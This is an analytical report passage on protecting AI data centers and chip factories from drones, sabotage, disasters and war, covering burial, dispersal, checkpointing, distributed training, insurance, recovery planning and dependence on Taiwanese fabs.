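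Supporters of private air defense argue that no government can protect every important building, and that owners would pay for equipment the army can't spare. Opponents warn that a damaged drone can fall on a nearby house, jamming can disrupt emergency radios and aircraft, and a nervous crew might fire at a police helicopter. In a war, guards who shoot at military drones may also lose their legal protection as civilians while doing so, and their weapons could strengthen an enemy's claim that the building is a military target.

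Much of the dispute is about who is in command. A crew that sees the military's radar data and fires only with the military's permission is much less likely to hit the wrong aircraft. The Ukrainian model is therefore easier to justify than a company acting alone, and it suits a country under daily attack. Outside a war, a drone near a data center is more likely to belong to a photographer than to an attacker, and shooting it down would probably put more people at risk than leaving it alone.

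### Camouflage and burial

Russia has tried to make companies responsible for some of this protection. A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, including against drones. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the country's experiments with nets, metal barriers and smoke screens. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft admitted that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. The decree gives companies a strong reason to spend on protection, but nets will not stop a large drone or a missile.

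In October the Ministry of Digital Development approved more detailed recommendations. According to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026), they divide critical data centers into three categories by the harm their loss would do. The top category, K1, covers sites where damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. K2 sites support important regional or industry systems, and K3 sites mainly serve one company. The ministry recommends making existing sites harder to see from the air and adding layers of defense. It recommends building new K1 sites underground or in bunkers and protecting their cooling and power as well as their servers.

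Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) describes recommendations that combine physical reinforcement with electronic warfare equipment and apply regardless of who owns the site. The Insider reports that prices for customers could rise by as much as 10 percent, which seems plausible for nets and walls but low for a bunker.

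Some Russian companies and officials are already considering underground data centers. Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about building one, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). A regional governor has proposed putting data centers in open-pit coal mines and planting parks on top as camouflage, according to an Ars Technica account quoted in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026).

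Camouflage can make a building harder to pick out in the last seconds of an attack. It is much less likely to keep a large campus secret from satellites, which can photograph the site throughout construction. Camouflage can't hide the site's heat either, because thermal cameras can detect the warm air or water leaving it.

Heat is also the main engineering limit on burial, because rock carries it away very slowly. If the wall of an underground hall is 20°C warmer than the rock ten meters behind it, each square meter of wall loses only about five watts. A 100-megawatt data center, which uses a twelfth of the power Abilene needs, would require 20 square kilometers of wall to shed its heat this way.

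The heat has to leave in air or water instead. Air that warms by 10°C would have to flow at about 8,300 cubic meters per second. Even at ten meters per second, which is a strong wind, the exhaust shafts would need a total opening about the size of two basketball courts, and the intake shafts would need the same. Water would need far smaller pipes, because a flow of about 2.4 cubic meters per second would be enough. But the warm water then needs a river, a lake, the sea or cooling towers on the surface.

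Underground data centers exist where cold water is close. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway occupies a former mineral mine and uses water from the fjord beside it for cooling. A coal pit far from a large river would be much harder to cool, and builders would also face groundwater and unstable ground. Any underground site needs escape routes, smoke extraction, exhaust pipes for its generators and tunnels wide enough for heavy equipment.

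Burying a data center protects its chips more than its ability to keep running. An attack on the surface equipment could still stop the servers, but the servers would survive, and the owner would wait for new pumps and cooling towers instead of new chips. Burial is worthwhile for a country like Russia that struggles to replace its chips. For a company that can still choose another country, a site out of range of attack is usually cheaper and quicker to build.

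### Testing the result

Exercises test whether the protections described in written plans and certificates work in practice. The simplest kind is a discussion in which managers talk through an attack and find out who would make each decision. Other exercises test the site itself, for example by sending a person without a pass to the door or by timing how long the police take to reach the gate after an alarm. To test the power supply, the operator can disconnect the site from the grid at an agreed hour and see whether the generators carry the real load. Organizers need to warn the police in advance and keep guards' weapons out of a mock intrusion, so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack.

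Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a site is secure. A site that passes ten independent drills in a row could still fail about one time in four, because a site with that failure rate would pass all ten about 5 percent of the time. It takes roughly 30 straight passes to be similarly confident that the failure rate is below one in ten. Small tests at odd hours are therefore more informative than one large annual exercise that everyone expects.

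Outside inspectors notice problems that staff no longer see, as long as the inspectors don't depend on the people they inspect. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the site's designs. The SL5 Task Force's draft lets a company's own security chief certify its secure areas, though Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether this gives meaningful assurance. CIP-014 is better because it requires reviewers from outside the company. But the owner still chooses and pays them, so regulators should sometimes send their own inspectors.

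Even a heavily guarded site can have security that doesn't work in practice. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that an important camera had been out of order for months and that guards had grown so used to false alarms that they reacted slowly. Investigators later found a copy of a security exam in a patrol car that the guards had not yet taken. Security staff also mishandled alarms at Metcalf when burglars stole construction equipment there in August 2014, sixteen months after the shooting.

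An inspector can look for the same signs at a data center:

- The repair list shows cameras or sensors that have been broken for months.
- Guards silence alarms without checking them.
- Staff always know the date of the next drill.
- The emergency plan names people who have left the company.
- Engineers start the generators every month but never connect them to the servers.
- The same fault appears in several inspection reports in a row.

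Most of these faults are cheap to fix, and an operator should fix them before it buys a higher fence or more sensors. New sensors will add little if guards already ignore the old ones.

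## Spreading compute and recovering from a loss

No defense stops every attack, so an operator also has to plan for losing a site. Dispersal means spreading compute over several sites so that no single loss is decisive. It replaces a small chance of losing all the compute with a larger chance of losing part of it, but it doesn't make attacks rarer or reduce the average loss.

### What four sites buy

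Suppose every site has a 2 percent chance of destruction each year. A company with all its compute at one site then has a 2 percent chance of losing all of it. If the company divides it equally among four sites with independent risks, it still loses an average of 2 percent a year. The chance of losing at least one site in a year rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent, but the chance of losing all four falls to 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

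That last figure is far too optimistic, because real sites always share some risks. The right-hand column below shows the results if a quarter of each site's risk (0.5 percentage points) comes from an event that would destroy all four.

| In one year | One site | Four independent sites | Four sites that share a quarter of their risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of compute lost | 2% | 2% | 2% |
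| Chance of losing at least one site | 2% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Chance of losing half the compute or more | 2% | 0.23% | 0.63% |
| Chance of losing everything | 2% | 0.000016% | 0.5% |

The shared event makes total loss about 30,000 times more likely than it would be if the sites were independent. Building more sites would hardly help, since even ten would have a 0.5 percent chance of all being lost at once.

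Data centers often share causes of failure. Developers have put several within about 20 miles (32 km) of one another in places such as Abilene and Virginia, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026), so one storm can damage many at once. According to Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, the insurance broker Howden found that 20 US locations account for about 80 percent of the data center floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hail in the past ten years. Sites hundreds of miles apart can still depend on one grid or gas pipeline. They can also share a supplier, so a fault in one battery model or one cooling-system software update can stop them all.

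A deliberate attacker can also disable more than one site, as Amazon and Yandex found. A second site helps against a state at war only if it is out of range or has much better air defense. A planner can go through the company's sites two at a time and list every event that could disable both.

### What the second site has to hold

For stored data, the second site needs a full copy, the encryption keys and the list of who can access which data. If the company waits for the second site to confirm every change, a strike on the first site destroys no confirmed data, but each change takes longer, because a signal needs about 10 milliseconds to reach a site 1,000 kilometers away through fiber and return. Copying a few seconds later avoids the delay and puts only the latest changes at risk. Automatic copying also spreads mistakes, such as an accidental deletion, so the company needs some older copies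 that its everyday systems can't change. Preparing to switch sites is fairly cheap for stored data because storage costs far less than AI chips. Amazon's customers in the Gulf who had copies in other regions could restart there, while others lost data for good.

Serving users takes the model's weights, the software around them and enough free chips. The weights are easy to copy to other sites, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up only 2 terabytes, but the chips are expensive. To survive the loss of one site without cutting service, a company with two equal sites needs twice the capacity it uses, while a company with four equal sites needs only a third more than it uses. Until a site is lost, the extra chips can earn money by doing work that the company can pause, such as experiments or overnight jobs. When a site is lost, users may notice a short interruption and slightly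 slower answers.

Resuming a training run requires a recent checkpoint, the training data, the code and a large group of chips on a fast network. A company can copy the first three in advance, but a spare cluster of the right size could cost billions of dollars. A company that loses its cluster will usually have to continue on a smaller one or take chips away from other work. A run with 60 days left would take about 120 days on a cluster half the size.

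### How often to save a training run

Large clusters break down so often that developers save checkpoints even without any threat of attack. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes the work done since the last checkpoint. A standard rule, which *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) traces to a 1974 result by Young, gives the best interval:

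**Interval = √(2 × saving time × mean time between failures)**

The rule minimizes the total time lost to saving and to failures. If each save stops the chips for a time *s* and the company saves every *T*, saving uses a share *s*/*T* of the time. A failure comes at a random moment, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. With one failure every *M*, that wastes a share *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, at *T* = √(2*sM*).

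If a save takes one minute and failures come every three hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then each take about 5 percent of the time, so the chips spend roughly 90 percent of it making progress. Many systems do most of the saving in the background while training continues. If this shortens the pause to five seconds, the best interval falls to five and a half minutes and the total waste to about 3 percent.

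Measurements from a run on 504 GPUs fit the theory fairly well. The run's developers saved every 2.2 hours during one stage, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.98 hours over 23 unplanned or early stops, a little under half the interval. Individual losses varied a lot. Some stops came minutes after a save, while unexpected failures could lose two to three hours of training. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, used the same method and chose to save every 48 minutes. The method gives that interval if, for example, a save takes 48 seconds and the run fails once a day.

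*SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that a cluster's time between failures shrinks in proportion to its number of GPUs. The 504-GPU cluster failed about every 56 hours, so a cluster of 100,000 equally reliable GPUs would fail about every 17 minutes. At that size, restarting the whole cluster can waste more time than repeating the lost work.

Attacks are much too rare to affect how often a company should save checkpoints, but they do affect where it should keep them. A fire that destroys the cluster will also destroy any checkpoint stored beside it. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes, because it includes the training software's running averages as well as the weights. A line carrying 100 gigabits a second can copy that to another site in about 19 minutes.

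A company could therefore send every checkpoint off site as it is saved, and the newest complete copy there would never be more than about 38 minutes old. On a line a tenth as fast, each copy would take about three hours, and the company could send only some of the checkpoints. Even then, a strike on the training campus would destroy only a few hours of progress, while rebuilding the lost computing capacity would take more than a year.

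### Training one model at several sites

A training run spread across several sites could lose one and continue without moving. The obstacle is communication between the sites. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, and a step may last only seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line.

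DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends a summary of how the copy has changed. The sites combine these summaries and continue from the result. A later version sends only 4 bits per parameter, which would take 40 seconds on the same line. If a step lasts ten seconds and the sites exchange summaries every 100 steps, the line is busy 4 percent of the time. DiLoCo can match ordinary training, but the copies diverge between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that longer gaps make the final model worse.

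The original DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes that wait. A central program collects whatever summaries arrive within a short time, gives more weight to groups of chips that have done more work, and lets the rest catch up later. The team trained a model with 5 billion parameters while simulating the failures of 1.2 million chips that each break down once a year. With eight separate groups, the chips did useful work 88 percent of the time, against 58 percent for ordinary training that could also drop failed chips. The models trained by the two methods scored almost the same on text (69.8 and 69.7) and close on images (58.6 and 59.4).

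In a smaller test with chips of different speeds, the image score dropped from 37.6 to 25.7 when the central program merged each summary as soon as it arrived. When the program waited briefly for more summaries, the score rose back to 37.0.

Other tests had real distance or bad connections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a run in which Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training in one data center. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that exchange summaries over 1,000 kilometers of fiber and measured how much the model's final error rose when each site missed some exchanges:

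| Exchanges missed | Short outages | Long outages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| 21 to 25% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

The figures for 2 percent are too small to distinguish from chance. When sites missed about a quarter of the exchanges, long outages, the kind an attack causes, did more than twice as much harm as short ones. However, Reddy's model had only 22,000 parameters. A 70-million-parameter language model got only about 2 percent worse when sites missed a fifth of the exchanges, but that result comes from a single short run.

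Corrupted data was more dangerous than missing data. A one-in-a-million error rate in the few bits that set each number's scale ruined the language model's run. After an attack, a damaged site should therefore stay disconnected until engineers have checked the data it sends.

None of these experiments shows that a leading model would survive the destruction of a campus. A trillion-parameter model is about 80 times larger than the one trained across four regions, and the chips lost in Google's simulation came back after a while. The central program is also a weak point if its only copy is in the destroyed building. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization with approximate synchronization, which handles communication failures better but may make training less stable.

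AI companies already train models across several sites, mainly because no single site has enough power. Google trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI later did the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that dedicated fiber connected its new campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same model. Spreading a run across sites can make it more fragile. If each site has a 2 percent chance of being lost in a given year, a run that needs four sites at every step has a 7.8 percent chance of being stopped. Spreading the run makes it safer only if the software can continue with three sites.

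### Replacing the equipment

After an attack, the owner has to wait for chips and transformers like any other buyer, and paying more may not shorten the wait. The quickest replacements are often chips the company has already ordered for its next campus. If it can send them to a surviving site with spare power and cooling, it loses future growth instead of present capacity. A supply contract can settle in advance whether the buyer may redirect deliveries after a disaster. Exact replacements may no longer be on sale, and newer chips can need more power and cooling than the old hall provides.

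Mutual aid has limits. Members of the American utilities' joint program for spare transformers have to hand them over only after a terrorist attack on a substation and a presidential declaration of emergency, so the program might not help a data center owner who loses a transformer to ordinary arson. AI companies could promise to rent each other chips in an emergency, but the agreement would have to state how many, at what price, how soon, and which customers the lender would turn away. A company may also refuse to put its model on a competitor's machines, and companies with neighboring campuses could lose them on the same day.

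### What insurance pays for

A large campus is now worth more than the insurance market can easily cover. In *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test*, the S&P analyst Delpuech (2026) puts the insurable value of one at $20 billion to $30 billion, compared with limits of $5 billion to $10 billion for projects such as bridges and tunnels. The broker Willis estimates that the market can offer up to $15 billion of cover for one large data center, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). That is less than half of what Abilene cost. Willis adds that many firms buy more cover than they need, which is true for a fire that stops at one building but not for a missile attack on a whole campus. Delpuech expects owners to keep carrying much of the risk of lost business and destroyed computers.

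Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so a payout can depend on who ordered the attack. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* warns that some insurers may refuse to pay for cyberattacks by suspected state proxies even when the state's involvement is unproven. The same dispute could arise over arson by paid agents, which Lithuanian officials suspect in Vilnius. The law firm also notes that many outages begin at a power plant or transmission line the data center's owner doesn't own. Cover for these losses depends on how the policy defines a supplier and how direct the connection must be.

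For terrorism in the United States, a federal law known as TRIA makes the government share the cost. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, but businesses don't have to buy it, as the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Extension Act (TRIA)* explains. The program pays out in stages:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, which requires at least $5 million in losses.
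2. Insured losses across the industry pass $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums from the year before.
4. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that.

Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in premiums faces a $5 billion claim. It pays the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $4.6 billion, for a total of $1.32 billion, and the government pays the other $3.68 billion. The government may later recover some of this through a charge on policies. Attacks with purely domestic motives have qualified since 2007. An attack in the Gulf would not qualify, nor would one in a war declared by Congress.

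The federal terrorism insurance program has never paid out, according to Hemenway (2026), *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, so nobody knows how quickly the Treasury would certify an attack on a data center. The program expires on 31 December 2027. Both houses of Congress have voted to extend it to 2034, but in late November 2026 they still had to reconcile their bills. The House version would raise the $5 million minimum to $10 million from 2029, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. Owners should check how a lapse would affect their policies. When the program lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had prepared took effect at once and customers lost their terrorism cover without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator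 Crapo's office.

### A recovery plan and how to rehearse it

People come first in any recovery plan, and the equipment with the longest waiting time should come earlier than managers might expect. A plan for losing a campus could follow this order:

1. Account for everyone on site, treat the injured, and keep staff away until the emergency services say it is safe to return.
2. Have a named manager, or a deputy in another city, declare the site lost within an hour.
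3. Disconnect the site, so that damaged data can't overwrite good copies elsewhere.
4. Move the most important customers to the remaining sites, following a list that managers agreed on beforehand. Pause training if they need its chips.
5. Restore stored data and check it before customers use it.
6. Photograph the damage for the police and insurers before anyone clears it.
7. Order transformers, switchgear and chips in the first few days, even if the final design will change.
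8. Restart training from the last checkpoint that passes its checks.
9. Reopen undamaged buildings one at a time, then decide whether to rebuild on the same land.

A site's recovery plan has to work when the site itself is unavailable. In October 2021 a faulty command cut Facebook's data centers off from the internet and disabled many of the tools engineers would normally have used to fix the problem. Contact lists and passwords therefore need copies at another site and, in some cases, on paper.

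A rehearsal can start with a restore test, in which engineers who don't normally run the system load a backup onto empty machines and see whether the service starts. They record how long the restore took and how much recent data was missing, and compare both with what the company promised its customers. To test recovery of a training run, they can restart it from an off-site checkpoint on a cluster of a different size, since software set up for the original number of chips may fail.

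The next step is to switch off a whole site at an agreed hour, first at night and later on a busy day. Yandex had practiced losing one data center but not two, so a company with several sites should also rehearse losing a second site before the first has recovered. Organizers can make the exercise harder by barring staff at the "lost" site from helping.

### Dispersal or hardening

Whether to spread compute across several sites or harden one depends mainly on the attacker. Suppose a $30 billion campus has a 2 percent yearly chance of destruction, and losing at least half its compute would cost the company another $40 billion in business. Hardening the campus costs $100 million a year and halves the risk from people on the ground, but does nothing against missiles. Splitting it among four sites costs $300 million a year in extra land, substations and guards. The four sites share a quarter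 of their risk, as in the first table, and the company can cope with losing one by postponing training.

| Yearly cost of protection plus expected loss | Attackers on the ground | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| One site | $1.40 billion | $1.40 billion |
| One hardened site | $0.80 billion | $1.50 billion |
| Four sites without hardening | $1.15 billion | $1.15 billion |

With these numbers, hardening is better against arsonists and dispersal is better against missiles. Using four sites doesn't reduce the average loss of buildings and chips. Its only advantage is keeping the business running, so it is worth the money only if a large outage would cost the company more than about $22 billion. An outage may well cost less than that for a developer that uses a campus only for training. More sites also mean more neighbors to satisfy and more places for inspectors to visit.

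Keeping a third more chips, so that customers notice nothing when one of the four sites fails, would cost about $10 billion, or $2 billion a year over five years. That is more than the entire expected loss, so revenue from other work would have to cover most of the cost of the extra chips. Spreading copies of a model across sites is far cheaper than spreading chips, because a 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on one large hard drive.

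## Protecting chip factories

A half-finished chip can't be backed up the way an AI model can be copied to another city in minutes. Chipmakers print many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that spends about three months in production. If an accident ruins a wafer in its last week, the chipmaker has to start again on a blank one. A chip factory can therefore lose weeks or months of output from an interruption that delays a data center by a few hours.

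### What a stoppage destroys

The number of wafers at risk in a fab is roughly the number it starts each month multiplied by the months each one takes to finish. The OECD's *The chip landscape* puts the average fab for advanced logic chips, which include AI chips, at 72,000 wafers a month, counted as if they were all eight inches wide. Leading fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the real number is about 32,000. At three months per wafer, such a fab holds about 96,000 unfinished wafers. If each would sell for $15,000, the total is about $1.4 billion in sales. If an event ruined every wafer but spared the machines, the fab could restart the next day but would ship nothing for three months.

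Most disruptions ruin only some of a factory's wafers. A brief power loss can spoil the wafers inside machines at the time and stop the fans that keep dust out. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machines that print the finest patterns work to tolerances often smaller than an atom. Small changes in temperature, vibration or cleanliness reduce the number of usable chips.

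Those machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Every fab that produces the most advanced AI chips needs them, and ASML delivered just 44 in 2024. Other supplies come from a few places too. Companies in the United States, Japan and the European Union hold 91 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to Evertiq (2025). Japan makes most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats each wafer. Before 2022, two companies in Ukraine supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas that older printing machines need for their lasers. Both stopped work when Russia invaded, and chipmakers got by on stocks and other suppliers.

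### What accidents have cost

Accidents give the best evidence of recovery times, because chipmakers have had many more of them than attacks.

| Accident | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake in southern Taiwan, January 2025 | NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) for TSMC after insurance | A few days to resume normal production |
| Fire at a Renesas fab in Naka, Japan, March 2021 | About ¥17 billion ($156 million) in sales for each month without production | Four weeks to restart, three months to reach full capacity |
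| 13-minute power cut in Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | About 6 exabytes of flash memory for Western Digital, one of two companies sharing the site | About a month |
| Contaminated photoresist at a TSMC fab, January 2019 | About $550 million in revenue for the quarter | TSMC expected to make up the shortfall in the next quarter |

TSMC had to scrap wafers after the 2025 earthquake but found no structural damage to its fabs (TSMC, 2025). It did not say how many wafers it lost. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* put the number at up to 20,000, while press estimates collected by TrendForce add up to more than 55,000 at two fabs. The earthquake cost TSMC less than 1 percent of that quarter's revenue. A stronger but more distant earthquake in April 2024 cost it only NT$3 billion and left its EUV machines unharmed, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates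 TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake*.

The Naka fire did much more lasting damage, although it burned only about 600 square meters. Renesas had to clean soot out of the production area and replace more than 20 machines. The factory made older kinds of chips, mainly for cars, so suppliers could find most of the replacements quickly. A leading fab that lost several EUV machines would have to compete with ASML's other customers for replacements.

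None of these accidents destroyed a leading fab, so new construction is a better guide to how long a full rebuild would take. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of building to volume production.

### Grenoble and later attacks

The clearest case of sabotage against chipmakers took place near Grenoble, France, in April 2022. On the night of 3 April, a fire damaged a substation that supplied STMicroelectronics' chip factory in Crolles. The following night, a second fire burned nine power lines under a road bridge. Département de l'Isère's *Incendie de lignes électriques* (2022) reports that the prosecutor considered the second fire criminal and linked to the first.

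According to Lubrano, the attackers were anarchists who accused two companies of helping to police and enslave people. The second was Soitec, which makes specialized wafers nearby. The attack also cut power to thousands of residents and hundreds of other businesses. Département de l'Isère's *Pont de Brignoud* (2022) reports that the fire under the bridge lasted seven hours and damaged the structure so badly that the authorities closed it completely, so neighbors lost a road as well.

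Later attackers also targeted the power supply. The people who claimed the 2025 sabotage around Cannes said they were partly targeting "technological factories of great importance" in the area. The Connexion's *Blackouts in south of France* reports three incidents in less than 48 hours that disrupted power to more than 200,000 homes. Investigators had not yet identified who was behind them.

Armies have attacked chip plants. In January 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Kremniy EL in Bryansk, which makes electronics for Russian weapons, and the company suspended production. In the best-known recent insider case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers in August 2025 with stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometer process, but nobody accused them of damaging anything.

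### Four ways to limit the loss

Power conditioning deals with the most common power problem, a dip in voltage that lasts less than a second. Under the industry standard SEMI F47, machines must keep working if the voltage halves for a fifth of a second. Batteries and flywheels can cover longer dips. Few large fabs could run everything through a long blackout, because each draws more than 100 megawatts. Engineers give backup power first to safety systems, such as the exhaust for toxic gases, and then to the equipment that keeps wafers clean.

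Finished chips stored away from the fab help customers through a stoppage, but AI chips are expensive to stockpile because they lose value as better ones appear. At the average fab described above, three months of output is worth $1.4 billion. If that stock loses a quarter of its value each year, holding it costs about $360 million a year. For a stoppage that happens once in 50 years, the stock is worth holding only if the stoppage would cost the chipmaker and its customers more than $18 billion in total.

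Cheap chips that stay useful for years are much better to stockpile. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, Toyota had its suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips, which helped it keep building cars early in the 2021 shortage. Data center owners could do the same with the small power and control chips in their servers, because a missing part worth a few dollars can delay an expensive machine.

Fabs can rely on a second supplier for gases and chemicals if they have tested the alternative in advance. Finding a second supplier for the chips themselves is much harder, because engineers design an advanced chip for one company's manufacturing process, and adapting it to another's can take a year or more. There is also little other capacity to convert to making advanced chips. The OECD found that 96 percent of the 48 fabs able to make advanced logic chips make nothing else, while fabs for older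 chips lack the necessary machines.

A chip can be made at a second plant without a redesign if both plants use the same process. Intel has long copied the machines and settings of one plant into the next so that either can make the same product. Customers still have to test their designs at the second plant before they need it. The chip designer AMD has done this in Phoenix for one generation of its server processors, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

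### Why dispersal costs more

Four small data centers can do much the same work as one large one, but four small fabs would be far less efficient. Suppose one step in the process needs a €200 million machine that can handle all the wafers from a large fab. If the company builds four fabs a quarter of the size, it needs four of these machines, costing €800 million in total, and each stands idle three quarters of the time. The same happens at many other steps. The OECD notes that advanced fabs are getting larger for this reason.

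A data center with free chips can take over another's customers within minutes, but a fab with free machines needs about three months to deliver its first replacement chips. Spare fabs are also expensive. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 fabs and packaging plants in the United States, an average of $22 billion each, so a company is unlikely to build one just to keep it in reserve. Spreading production across several sites makes financial sense only if every plant has enough regular orders to keep it busy.

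### How much depends on Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chipmaking range from less than a fifth to more than nine tenths because they measure different things. TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). Its share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Taiwan has only 18 percent of the world's wafer production when older and simpler chips are included, according to Evertiq. The 90 percent figure matters most for AI, although it is for TSMC as a whole, and the company now makes some of its chips in Arizona.

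American fabs have more than half of Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic chips (0.84 million wafers a month against 1.55 million), according to the OECD's September 2025 data. These figures may understate American dependence on Taiwan for the leading AI chips, which use processes of 5 nanometers or less, because they cover all logic capacity below 20 nanometers. The OECD also warns that its sources tend to overstate capacity for the finest processes.

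Like Taiwan, South Korea is a bottleneck. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and South Korea has almost twice as much capacity for ordinary memory chips as China, which comes second. A war in Korea could therefore stop the production of AI hardware even if every fab in Taiwan kept working.

TSMC's campus in Phoenix is the largest attempt to spread production. This was its status in early December 2026:

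| Arizona fab | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | Making 4-nanometer-class chips | Since late 2024 |
| Second | Building finished in 2025; equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 | No known date |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No date announced |

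The equipment dates come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). At the ceremony for the fifth fab, President Trump put the total investment at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, Reuters, 2026). The first fab gets about as many usable chips from each wafer as TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix.

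A working fab in Arizona does not yet provide an independent supply of chips, because another plant still has to join the processor and its memory in a single package. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the company is building one of the world's largest packaging bases in southern Taiwan. The Arizona fabs are also in the same metropolitan area, so a regional power or water failure could affect all of them.

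Europe is further behind. In September 2026 ASML said it had sold "absolutely nothing" there that year, according to DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*.

### Does concentration deter an attack or invite one?

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield." They argue that an invasion would cut China off from chips its own economy needs and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. Critics say the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan makes it a more tempting target, because China could seek to capture the factories or deny their output to its rivals.

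China's restraint so far is weak evidence that Taiwan's chip industry deters an invasion. China also did not invade in the 38 years between the end of the Chinese civil war in 1949 and the founding of TSMC in 1987. American military power and the difficulty of crossing the Taiwan Strait could explain its restraint in both periods.

Export controls have probably weakened Taiwan's "silicon shield". China has less to lose from a halt in Taiwan's chip production if it already can't buy the best chips made there. Some Taiwanese also fear that new American fabs will reduce Washington's interest in defending the island. Haver Analytics disagrees, because TSMC's research and most valuable know-how remain in Taiwan. That argument holds for now but will weaken if TSMC's Arizona fabs start making the newest chips at the same time as those in Taiwan.

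The case that China would invade to capture the fabs is also weak. Fabs need foreign parts, chemicals and service engineers, which would probably stop arriving after an invasion. Depriving rivals of chips is a more plausible motive, since a government that expected a long contest over AI might accept heavy losses if it thought its rivals would lose more. China could stop the fabs without damaging them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and a blockade could eventually cut the power. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, so chips are more likely to affect the timing of a war and the losses from it than to cause one.

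### Disabling the machines remotely

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML could remotely shut down TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The sources said ASML had reassured the Dutch government about this ability. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. No independent source has confirmed how the shutdown works, who could order it or whether it is reversible.

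A remote shutdown may add little to what would happen anyway. The machines need so much maintenance that they would soon stop without ASML's spare parts, and according to Evertiq's *ASML*, the specialists who run them probably wouldn't stay through an invasion. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, similarly told CNN, "Nobody can control TSMC by force." A remote shutdown would mainly stop the machines sooner, so that an occupier could not finish the wafers already in the fab.

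Disabling the machines could discourage an invader who wants working fabs, but it would not deter one who wants to deprive others of chips. AI companies elsewhere would lose their supply just as they would after a missile strike. A shutdown injures nobody, though, and might be reversible, which makes it preferable to a 2021 proposal by the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded.

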